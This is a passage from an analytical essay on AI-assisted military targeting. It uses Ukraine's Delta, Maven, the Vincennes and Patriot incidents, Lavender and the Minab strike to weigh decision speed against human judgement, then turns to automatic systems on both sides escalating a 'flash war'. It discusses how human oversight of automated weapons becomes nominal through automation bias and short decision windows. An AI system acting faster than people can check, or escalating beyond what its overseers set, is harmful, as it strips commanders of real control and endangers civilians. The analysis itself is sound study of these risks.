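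NATO allies disagree about whether to buy Palantir's Maven for themselves. Poland signed a contract in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The Bundeswehr is doing without it, according to Seyfferth (2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*), although the German army has used NATO's version in exercises.

### Minutes in Ukraine

Ukraine offers evidence from a long war against a capable enemy. Its Delta software merges drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images into one digital map and distributes targets to drone crews. It has cut the time to plan and carry out a drone strike to between three and five minutes, according to NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, which summarises an August 2026 report in The New York Times. In the exposure example, a force that fast would catch between 61% and 74% of the launchers.

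Ukraine's 8th Corps says that it used to write a report on a target, send it up the chain of command and wait for a decision, sometimes for up to three days. A part of Delta called Target Hub now shows at once which units can reach the target, and the command assigns one of them, much as a taxi app assigns the nearest car. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026) adds that the system stops several units from attacking the same target and wasting ammunition. Most of the time saved comes from dropping the written report and several layers of approval. A shared map and a simpler rule about who may decide would save much of that time without any AI.

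Ukrainian artillery uses a similar program, GIS Arta. With it, going from acquiring a target to issuing the fire mission can take as little as 30 to 45 seconds, according to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*. As at Project Convergence, this doesn't include the shell's flight time. The program also lets batteries spread out, fire and move on within minutes instead of hours. This gives Russian guns less time to fire back, which may matter more to a gun crew than shooting faster.

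Delta does use AI to detect targets. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said its automatic detection found 70% of Russian hardware and took 2.2 seconds on average. That is about 1% of a three-minute loop, so faster detection would barely shorten the loop, but more complete detection would help. If the software found 90% of the vehicles instead of 70%, and people found none of those it missed, Ukraine could attack 29% more. Cutting the loop from three minutes to 20 seconds would catch about 31% more in the exposure example. The two gains are nearly equal, but only the shorter loop puts pressure on the person who approves the attack.

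People still work inside these short loops. After the software marks something in a video, a person has to validate it before it becomes available to other crews and commanders, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The speed of a second attempt may matter as much as the speed of the first. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* describes a duty officer who saw a Russian soldier running along a line of trees and entered the position. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, and the officer sent the location and a video to two other units so they could try.

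Not every strike is this fast. The Lowdown Blog (2025) lists unit readiness, target type, weather, terrain and distance among the causes of delay. Software can take bad weather into account, but it can't prevent the weather from delaying a drone.

### Speed without understanding

Boyd's followers consider orientation more important than speed, and DASH 2 and 3 barely tested orientation. The organisers set the problems and the participants looked for solutions, so nobody had to work out whether an enemy airstrike was a diversion. Ohlund seems to accept the point. He says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time", and that the experiments now give people ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

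Defenders of speed can reply that understanding the enemy takes time, and that software frees up that time. If Cukor is even roughly right, staff who no longer spend their days collecting data could spend them working out what the enemy wants. This argument holds if a headquarters uses the time that way, but a commander who demands more strikes will use it up. The published DASH results cover times, quantities and the share of usable plans, so they can't show how the saved time will be used.

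### Too few shells

Faster decisions also move the bottleneck from headquarters to the guns and their supplies. Suppose a battery has enough shells to attack ten targets a day, and software raises the number its headquarters can find and approve from ten to 60. The battery will still attack only ten, because it is now limited by supply lorries, gun barrels and tired crews, which further investment in software won't improve. Germany could reach this point early because its first order of loitering munitions is small.

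A battery with 60 targets and enough shells for ten can choose which to attack. If one target in six is a rocket launcher and the rest are lorries, the old headquarters would find one or two launchers a day among its ten targets. The new one finds ten and can fire all its shells at them. The same ammunition then destroys about six times as many launchers, and Target Hub saves some more shells by protecting against double attacks. Most of this gain comes from seeing more targets and choosing well among them. The battery must also be willing to let 50 targets go, which is difficult in an organisation that measures its success by the number of strikes.

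### Dummies don't drive away

Deception benefits from automation too. If a program mistakes one type of inflatable howitzer for a real one, it will probably do so every time and in every unit that uses it. An enemy can also adjust false radio signals as fast as the other side's software can read them.

Suppose that in the exposure example there are ten real howitzers, which stay for ten minutes on average, and 30 dummies, which never leave. The attacker has plenty of munitions but cannot tell the howitzers from the dummies at first sight. Someone could take one more minute to check with another sensor, which would identify 80% of the dummies. For simplicity, the check never rejects a real gun.

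| Loop | Real howitzers attacked | Dummies attacked | Share of attacks on real howitzers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min, no second look | 1.4 | 30 | 4% |
| 2 min, no second look | 8.2 | 30 | 21% |
| 20 s, no second look | 9.7 | 30 | 24% |
| 3 min, with a second look | 7.4 | 6 | 55% |

Speed helps against dummy howitzers, because by the time a slow attacker strikes, only the dummies are left. But once the loop is down to two minutes, cutting it further to 20 seconds barely improves the result. Taking an extra minute for a second look saves 24 munitions, and the attacker misses fewer than one additional real howitzer. The attacker has time for that minute only because the rest of the loop is short, which is the best reply to the sceptics. The munitions saved are also a reason not to shorten the loop by removing the second look.

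### Fast strikes in a long war

Ukraine's own figures are the strongest challenge to the view that the faster side wins. In two months of 2025, Ukraine used Delta to verify more than 130,000 hits on Russian targets, or over 2,000 a day. That is consistent with the daily number Shmyhal had given in a statement reported by Janes. A government at war has reason to publish high numbers, and not every hit means a loss. But even a much lower number would be enormous, yet the war was in its fifth year in August 2026, when strikes took three to five minutes.

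One reason is that armies replace what they lose. If an army has 1,000 vehicles, loses ten a day and receives eight new ones, it will run out after 500 days. If the other side's faster loop doubles the losses to 20 a day, it will run out after about 83 days. The faster loop would then be decisive, unless the army avoids running out by finding 20 replacements a day or by no longer driving vehicles where drones can see them.

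Supporters of speed answer that a quick victory is the wrong test. Ukraine is much smaller than Russia, and without its software it might have lost far more ground, though there is no way to test this. Russia also flies large numbers of drones near the front, so Ukraine has never been a fast army facing a slow one. The war therefore can't disprove the claim that a clear lead in speed brings victory, but it shows how hard such a lead is to get and keep.

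It also casts doubt on Allen and Husain's idea that a small force can win by concentrating faster than a large one. An attacker has to bring its vehicles together and move them across open ground, while a defender can wait under cover. When a strike took hours or days to arrange, vehicles could assemble for 15 minutes in reasonable safety. When it takes three to five minutes, a defender can hit them before they set off. Allen and Husain would use drones instead, which gather faster and are cheaper to lose, but troops still have to follow the drones to hold the ground. Short loops on both sides may therefore favour the defender, which would help explain why a war with such fast strikes has moved so slowly.

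## Can a person still judge an attack in seconds?

Ukrainian crews can strike within three to five minutes, and a person still checks what the software has marked. The number of mistakes the check catches depends on how many targets arrive, how many people share the work and what they can see.

Suppose four reviewers receive 120 proposed targets an hour. Each of them takes 30 and can spend two minutes on each. If the software proposes 720 an hour, each reviewer takes 180 and has 20 seconds. The number of wrong targets they approve in an hour is

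$$N \times e \times (1 - c)$$

where $N$ is the number of proposals, $e$ is the share that are wrong, and $c$ is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewers catch. The table assumes that 5 percent of proposals are wrong, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of those in two minutes but only 30 percent in 20 seconds.

| Proposals an hour | Reviewers | Time for each | Wrong proposals | Wrong targets approved |
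|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4 | 2 min | 6 | 0.6 |
| 720 | 4 | 20 s | 36 | 25.2 |
| 720 | 24 | 2 min | 36 | 3.6 |

Six times as many proposals lead to 42 times as many mistaken approvals, because weaker checking also makes a mistaken approval seven times as likely for each proposal. A force could avoid the weaker checking by employing 24 reviewers, but the Bundeswehr is already short of people.

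These catch rates are invented, and real ones depend on more than time. On the US cruiser Vincennes, an officer missed an error even though the console in front of him showed the correct figure.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used.

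The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Captain William Rogers knew about the aircraft for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to decide.

Early on, an operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. Much of the crew then believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching. One sailor kept reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own display must have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening may reject data that don't fit. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence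 passed the reports on without checking his own console.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, adds a technical cause. The computer had given the airliner a new track number. When Rogers asked about the old one, he received a correct report, but about an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman.

More time would not necessarily have helped Rogers. His air-defence adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers waited until it was within ten miles because his ship had detected no emissions typical of a fighter. The aircraft was covering about six miles a minute, so waiting gave him about 100 more seconds. He spent most of that time on the speedboats and a jammed gun, and he might have learned more from a brief look at the altitude reading.

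The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive, because a climbing aircraft could also have attacked from that distance.

The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had a less advanced radar but correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, because he saw a steady climb and no fighter emissions. He kept his conclusion to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. His ship was not fighting speedboats, as the Vincennes was, but Rogers had brought some of that pressure on himself. Cox writes that Rogers had left his assigned station and followed the boats into Iranian waters against standing orders.

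### Two Patriot incidents

The crew of the Vincennes ignored accurate data, while American crews of the Patriot air-defence system trusted incorrect data during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft seemed to be flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

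The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a series of failures that began long before that minute:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. They were so broad that a descending jet could meet them.
- The Tornado's reply device had a fault that its crew did not know about.
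- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The US Army had trained crews to act fast, fire early and rely on the system's judgement.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minute was therefore long enough to avoid the mistake, but the crew's training discouraged waiting because a crew that waits while a real missile approaches may be killed.

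After this incident, commanders wanted a second look before every launch. To try to get one, they left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

On 2 April (FlightGlobal, 2004), radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own sensor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. The safeguard had worked as designed, because no launcher fired without a human order, but the officer had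 meant only to prepare the launchers.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But the coalition also flew some 41,000 sorties, and when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very rare error can account for a large share of engagements. Patriot batteries shot down only about one friendly sortie in 20,000, yet friendly aircraft made up two of their eleven engagements, or 18 percent, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

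The board found that the largely automatic procedures, the displays and the software were better suited to heavy missile attacks than to the war in Iraq. It called for more operator control. Hawley doubts that people can do this job reliably, because they're poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then stepping in at the right moment. He quotes an American general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

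After the second incident, the US Air Force tightened control by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to ask before a ballistic missile hits, so Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

The US Army has since changed its procedures and now trains crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests when events did not follow the script. An American warship's crew made a similar mistake in December 2024, when it shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The fighter's two crew members ejected safely.

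### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Air-defence crews have little time to decide because something is flying towards them, but in the war in Gaza the Israeli army largely set its own pace when it chose whom to attack.

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system that marks people as suspected militants. The army used it to mark tens of thousands of Gazans, according to an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, extracted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). Abraham reports that early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, according to The Washington Times (2024).

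The Israeli army disputes this account. It says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reports that the army rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools served a policy of mass killing. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reports that the army says such software only helps to manage intelligence.

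In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also think that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and point instead to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing their own practice, and the army's reply describes what analysts must do, which may differ from what they did. Another officer told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", which makes hurried reviews more believable. The figure is best treated as an allegation that may be true of some officers during part of the war.

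Even if the officer's account is accurate, more time would not have fixed the check it describes. Suppose Lavender wrongly marks 100 people, 90 of whom are men. A reviewer who checks only each person's sex will find ten of the errors, whether the check takes 20 seconds or two minutes. Finding the other 90 requires examining the evidence that linked each man to an armed group.

RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that hurried reviews probably resulted from automation bias, tiredness and pressure to approve many targets. Training can reduce automation bias, but only commanders can ease the pressure and tiredness by lowering quotas and giving reviewers longer breaks.

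### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Much more is publicly known about what the software did in the 2026 war with Iran than about how long people spent checking its proposals. Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture. It also identified the unit best placed to attack a target and suggested attack routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Iran's UN ambassador says that the United States and Israel also used AI against Iran in June 2025, but an adversary's accusation is little evidence of how people reviewed the targets.

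O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the number of targets reached 13,000 after a month. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets. He may be right, but he didn't say how long they had, and the number of targets alone doesn't prove it. Even at the first day's pace of about 42 targets an hour, 20 people doing nothing but review could have split the targets between them and spent nearly half an hour on each.

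The best-documented mistake happened on that first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, but other counts differ. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, although American officials have confirmed its involvement to several news organisations.

The building had once belonged to a military site. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the images they used were seven years old.

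Accounts of AI's role differ:

- Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. They blamed old images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, recounts.
- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision.
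- The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people.

A person may have approved a target that the software proposed using information people had failed to update. Semafor points out that a reviewer with the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Ten minutes with the old image would have helped that reviewer no more than ten seconds. A recent satellite image would have shown new walls and a separate entrance, and the staff could have waited for one because the school was a fixed building.

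Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned the faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it, though AI did not necessarily create it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it copies existing procedures.

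Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This is a sensible use of fast software, because a program that compared old and new images of every building on a target list could warn a reviewer within seconds that something had changed.

### Experiments with wrong advice

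Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They then received a recommendation from what they believed to be an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some recommendations were wrong. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

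The table shows the results for AI advice on the easier pictures, where people could see enough to find the right answer themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

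Wrong advice misled the cadets about one time in twelve, less than half as often as it misled the civilians. The researchers think training may explain the difference but cannot prove it.

They interpret the last row as distrust of good advice, which is probably an exaggeration. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice on each, which should give about 524 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

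Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of such distrust, saying its crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner. But Admiral Crowe wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people. The crew misread Aegis's altitude data, which is a different mistake from distrusting the system.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but a targeting officer has a harder job. The cadets made their own judgement before they saw the advice, while an officer usually starts with the software's proposal. The cadets also classified only ten aircraft, rather than 180 targets an hour, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The published results do not isolate the effect of time, so they cannot show what happens when the time available falls from two minutes to 20 seconds.

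*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists who worked with AI and found clear automation bias in about 7 percent of cases. Under time pressure, the pathologists relied more on the AI, and its help seemed to reduce the usual drop in their performance. But when automation bias occurred, time pressure made the errors more severe than haste alone would explain. If soldiers behave the same way, AI will improve officers' average decision under time pressure but make some of their worst decisions worse.

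Better software does not automatically solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate. Suppose a program makes five wrong proposals in every hundred and an alert reviewer catches 60 percent of them, so two get through. If an improved version makes 2.5 wrong proposals per hundred, but the reviewer has learned to trust it and catches only 20 percent, two still get through.

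### When a veto is control in name only

A person who supervises an automatic weapon has to notice its announcement, understand it, judge it and act, all before the weapon fires. The time left for judgement is

$$t_{\text{judge}} = t_{\text{window}} - t_{\text{notice}} - t_{\text{understand}} - t_{\text{act}}$$

Suppose an operator needs three seconds to notice an alert, eight to read the display and two to press the button that stops the attack. These steps take 13 seconds, so a 20-second window leaves seven seconds for judgement. A ten-second window leaves no time for judgement and is too short even to complete the steps, although the operator still has the formal right to stop the attack.

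Patriot needs someone to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it. An operator who is too confused to act therefore prevents the shot in the first mode and allows it in the second. An operator who stops the weapon also takes a personal risk, because the decision may kill the rest of the crew if the object really is a missile.

A reviewer also needs information the software did not use, or has to examine the software's evidence independently. The Patriot crew, without its communications equipment, could only look at the symbol the software had produced. American rules have long required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody has clearly defined the term. According to Hawley, developers and commanders may consider the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

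### Making the judgement earlier

People can still control a fast weapon by setting its limits beforehand, when they have time, as the defence ministry's distinction between control and interaction implies.

The Tornado case supports this. A second operator in the same battery would have seen the same misleading symbol and had the same minute to decide. A planner with a week could have written narrower criteria for identifying missiles, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Both measures protect aircraft without slowing the response to a real missile that meets the criteria.

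Narrower criteria can also let more enemy missiles through. Suppose that during a campaign, broad criteria lead to two attacks on friendly aircraft and stop all nine enemy missiles. Narrower criteria reduce the attacks on friendly aircraft to an average of 0.2 but miss one missile in 20, or an average of 0.45 of the nine. If each missile carries a small warhead towards an empty desert, the narrower criteria are clearly better. If each carries a chemical warhead towards a city, they may not be. Officers can weigh these risks in advance, but not in the last minute before impact.

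But control in advance can also fail, as it did in the same case. People chose Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement and training before the war, and they chose badly. Lavender raises a harder problem, because senior officers may have used control in advance to permit very heavy civilian losses. Two of Abraham's sources said that, in the first weeks, the army permitted them to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a single low-ranking militant. The army disputes this too. Deciding early gives people time to think, but it doesn't ensure that they are careful or replace their legal duties during the attack.

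Early decisions also go out of date. At Minab, people had classified the building long before the strike, and the classification was wrong by the time the missiles arrived. Limits set in advance work best when the facts behind them change slowly or when somebody is assigned to recheck them.

### Tired people and bad data

Supporters of automation also point out that people make many mistakes without AI. Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, two years before the US military first used Maven in a war. Another American strike there killed ten civilians in 2021 because somebody misidentified them. On the Vincennes, the crew got the aircraft's altitude wrong even though the radar showed it correctly.

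Bock and Schmarsow, the German flotilla admiral and major, argue that people suffer from stress and tend to make more mistakes as the pace increases. They write that only bad data impairs AI, and that speed does not cause it to make errors.

War produces a lot of bad data, and enemies add to it deliberately with dummies and camouflage. Air Force Times reported that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data published in 2024. A Ukrainian drone developer told the paper that automatic targeting found less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. Maven has improved since 2024, so the 30 percent figure is probably out of date, but camouflage will improve too.

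It is also hard to show that AI has reduced harm to civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had. The number of strikes involving Maven is still secret, so outsiders cannot properly separate the software's effect from changes in the war.

### What German officers want to be able to trace

Bock and Schmarsow, writing about AI in command while at the Bundeswehr's command and staff college, ask whether soldiers and parliament can still trust a decision that AI helped make, and whether anyone can still trace how it was reached. They argue that leaders and society must be able to trust the algorithms, and that a basic distrust of soldiers would lead people to reject AI in soldiers' hands.

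The two officers accept that giving AI more autonomy speeds up the command process but reduces people's influence on it. They would therefore give AI the most freedom in assessing the situation. They see no legal or purely military reason for a person to supervise that assessment, as long as the commander thinks critically about the results. They think people should be more involved in decisions that may kill, and acknowledge that this limits the time saved.

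This division is reasonable for planning a march or estimating fuel, but risky for choosing targets. In the Vincennes, Patriot and Minab cases, the decisive errors were in the assessment. A captain who hears "F-14, descending" and decides to fire may reason correctly from false information, and critical thinking helps only if he can see where that information came from. The traceability the officers demanded could help. If every proposed target had come with the date of its latest image and a list of the sensors that had detected it, a reviewer at Minab could have noticed within seconds that the image was seven years old.

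Bock and Schmarsow also imagine that one day the flight time of the shell could be the only delay between the report of an enemy and the strike. They add that a person must still decide, or be able to decide. At that speed, a person can do so only by approving the attack beforehand or stopping it in flight. An ordinary shell can't be stopped in flight, so a gun crew would need approval in advance.

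Hawley is more cautious about trust. He thinks crews should build it gradually from experience, learning when they can rely on the system and when they have to look more closely. This is the safer approach, since the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system before they had learned when it was wrong.

### Which attacks leave time for judgement

The case for automatic action is strongest when many missiles approach at once. Hawley, who is otherwise sceptical, believes that people approving each shot would be overwhelmed, and that supervising too closely could also stop the system from working. Human judgement is easiest to justify when the target is fixed and in a town. The table gives a rough guide to four situations.

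| Situation | Time available | What a person can add | When to make the main judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles approach a warship far from civilian traffic | Seconds | Very little | Before the attack, by setting the criteria and the mode |
| An unidentified aircraft flies near an air route | One to several minutes | Flight schedules, radio contact, other ships' assessments | Before and during the approach |
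| A rocket launcher stands beside a village | A few minutes | A look at the houses and the people nearby | Shortly before the strike |
| A building has been on a target list for years | Hours or days | New images and local information | Shortly before the strike, after a fresh check |

Unidentified aircraft are the hardest to judge. A crew may have time to ask another ship, but only if communications work and someone has practised asking. An automatic system may react too readily to an unusual flight path, and a frightened crew may see an attack that isn't there. Narrow threat criteria and safe corridors reduce these encounters, and a person with outside information can resolve some of the rest.

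In the earlier exposure example, one more minute of checking lets about one in ten of the launchers still there escape. A commander can decide before the battle where the extra check is worth that risk, for example near every inhabited village but not on an empty plain.

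## Do fast weapons on both sides make wars harder to control?

A commander can take an extra minute to decide on a strike near a village, but controls only one side's weapons. If the enemy's weapons also react automatically, the two systems can trigger each other in ways neither commander planned.

In a hypothetical case, a German frigate in the Baltic has switched its defences to automatic because Russian drones keep flying close to it. One drone approaches faster than usual, and the frigate shoots it down. The software of a Russian coastal battery classifies the launch as the start of an attack and fires two missiles, which the frigate intercepts. An allied rocket launcher with standing permission to strike any battery that fires on NATO ships then destroys the battery. Ten minutes after the drone appeared, Russia and NATO have attacked each other's forces. Nobody decided to start a battle,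 although people wrote all the rules that led to it and each rule is defensible on its own.

### Scharre's flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked at the Pentagon and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls this danger a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes interactions so fast that they escalate in ways people struggle to control. Competition drives this, since each side has to speed up to keep pace with the other. Their engineers also can't test the systems together beforehand, because neither side will show the enemy its software.

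A simple formula separates the effect of speed from the effect of the rules. If each side answers an action with one that is $r$ times as strong, then after $n$ replies the strength of the attacks is

$$S_n = S_0 \times r^n$$

If each reply is 1.2 times as strong as the action before it ($r = 1.2$), the thirtieth reply is about 237 times as strong as the first action. Software that replies every two seconds gets there in one minute, while people who take ten minutes over each reply need five hours, which is long enough for a minister to make a phone call. With $r = 0.8$, each reply is weaker than the last, so the clash dies out at either speed. Whether a clash grows therefore depends on the rules people set in advance, but faster replies leave them less time to notice that the rules are bad.

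Scharre told Rodriguez in an interview that we have no good answer to how to end a war that is happening at superhuman speed. The interview also covers the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel whose warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in 1983. Protocol required him to report an attack, but he correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. A program that applied the protocol would have passed the warning on. But people can also mistake a harmless aircraft for a threat, as the crew of the Vincennes did, so keeping a person in the process improves the odds of a good decision but doesn't guarantee one.

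The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law is more pessimistic about human oversight. It warns that commanders under time pressure may defer more and more to the machine, and that a person in the loop may then only delay escalation. Human intervention could even make things worse by adding uncertainty to an already unstable exchange.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The usual model for a flash war is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. It recovered most of the sudden fall within about twenty minutes.

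The two federal regulators that investigated traced the fall to one large sale. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with.

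At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's software paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then rose. Economists have disputed how much that one sale explains. A London trader later pleaded guilty to misleading the market with fake orders.

The comparison with war holds in several respects. The crash could happen without any of the firms whose programs drove the fall wanting it. The selling program used trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, although much of that volume was a reaction to its own selling. Military software could make a similar error. If one side's alert causes the other to go on alert, a program that counts the second alert as new evidence of an attack is reacting to its own side's behaviour. An enemy also has even more reason than a dishonest trader to send false signals.

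But an exchange can stop all trading in a contract at once, so no trader loses by obeying. Regulators later added circuit breakers for single stocks whose price moves too quickly, and Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack them. A side that stops firing on its own may lose ships while the other keeps firing. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law therefore wants ways to halt escalation on all sides of a conflict, but nobody has the authority to impose such a halt on Russia and NATO. Exchanges were also able to cancel more than 20,000 of that day's trades, which is impossible with missile strikes.

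The comparison with trading is too pessimistic in another respect, because a trade takes effect at once while a weapon may need minutes to reach its target. This gives people some time between strikes even if software on both sides decides instantly. A literal flash war is most plausible in cyberspace, or where ships, aircraft and missile batteries face each other at short range.

Each side can also build a crude circuit breaker into its own weapons, and the ICRC's proposed limit on the number of strikes in each operation would serve as one. If each side's weapons can strike only three times before a person has to approve more, an exchange with $r = 1.2$ stops after six replies, at about three times its original strength. This requires no referee, treaty or radio link. Defence against missiles in flight would need an exemption, because a fourth missile may sink a ship that stops intercepting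 after three.

### A war game with people

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, describe a war game that the American research organisation RAND used to explore the problem. The players played governments in an imagined conflict in East Asia, with forces that included autonomous systems. They could decide how much freedom to give these systems and used the settings to signal resolve. The systems' speed then led to escalation the players had not intended.

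The use of settings as signals is the more worrying result, because governments may choose machine speed for reasons unrelated to winning a fight. Switching a missile battery to automatic impresses an opponent because it makes a response harder to call off, but it also removes the time in which the two sides could clear up a misunderstanding. According to DefenceTalk's summary of the study, deterrence used to depend largely on people trying to understand other people. With machines involved, a government also has to predict how the enemy's software will interpret its actions, and its own software may misread a gesture that a diplomat would have understood.

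One war game can show how a crisis could escalate, but not how often that would happen. A better test would randomly assign similar players to face the same crisis with either fast or slow weapons. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used random assignment in 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security, but it varied what they knew about a rival's AI rather than the speed of their own weapons. Wong and colleagues recommend that armed forces evaluate new systems' potential to cause escalation before using them. None of the German defence ministry's nine published conditions specifically requires such an evaluation.

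### Language models in simulated crises

Since then, researchers have also put language models, the programs behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries.

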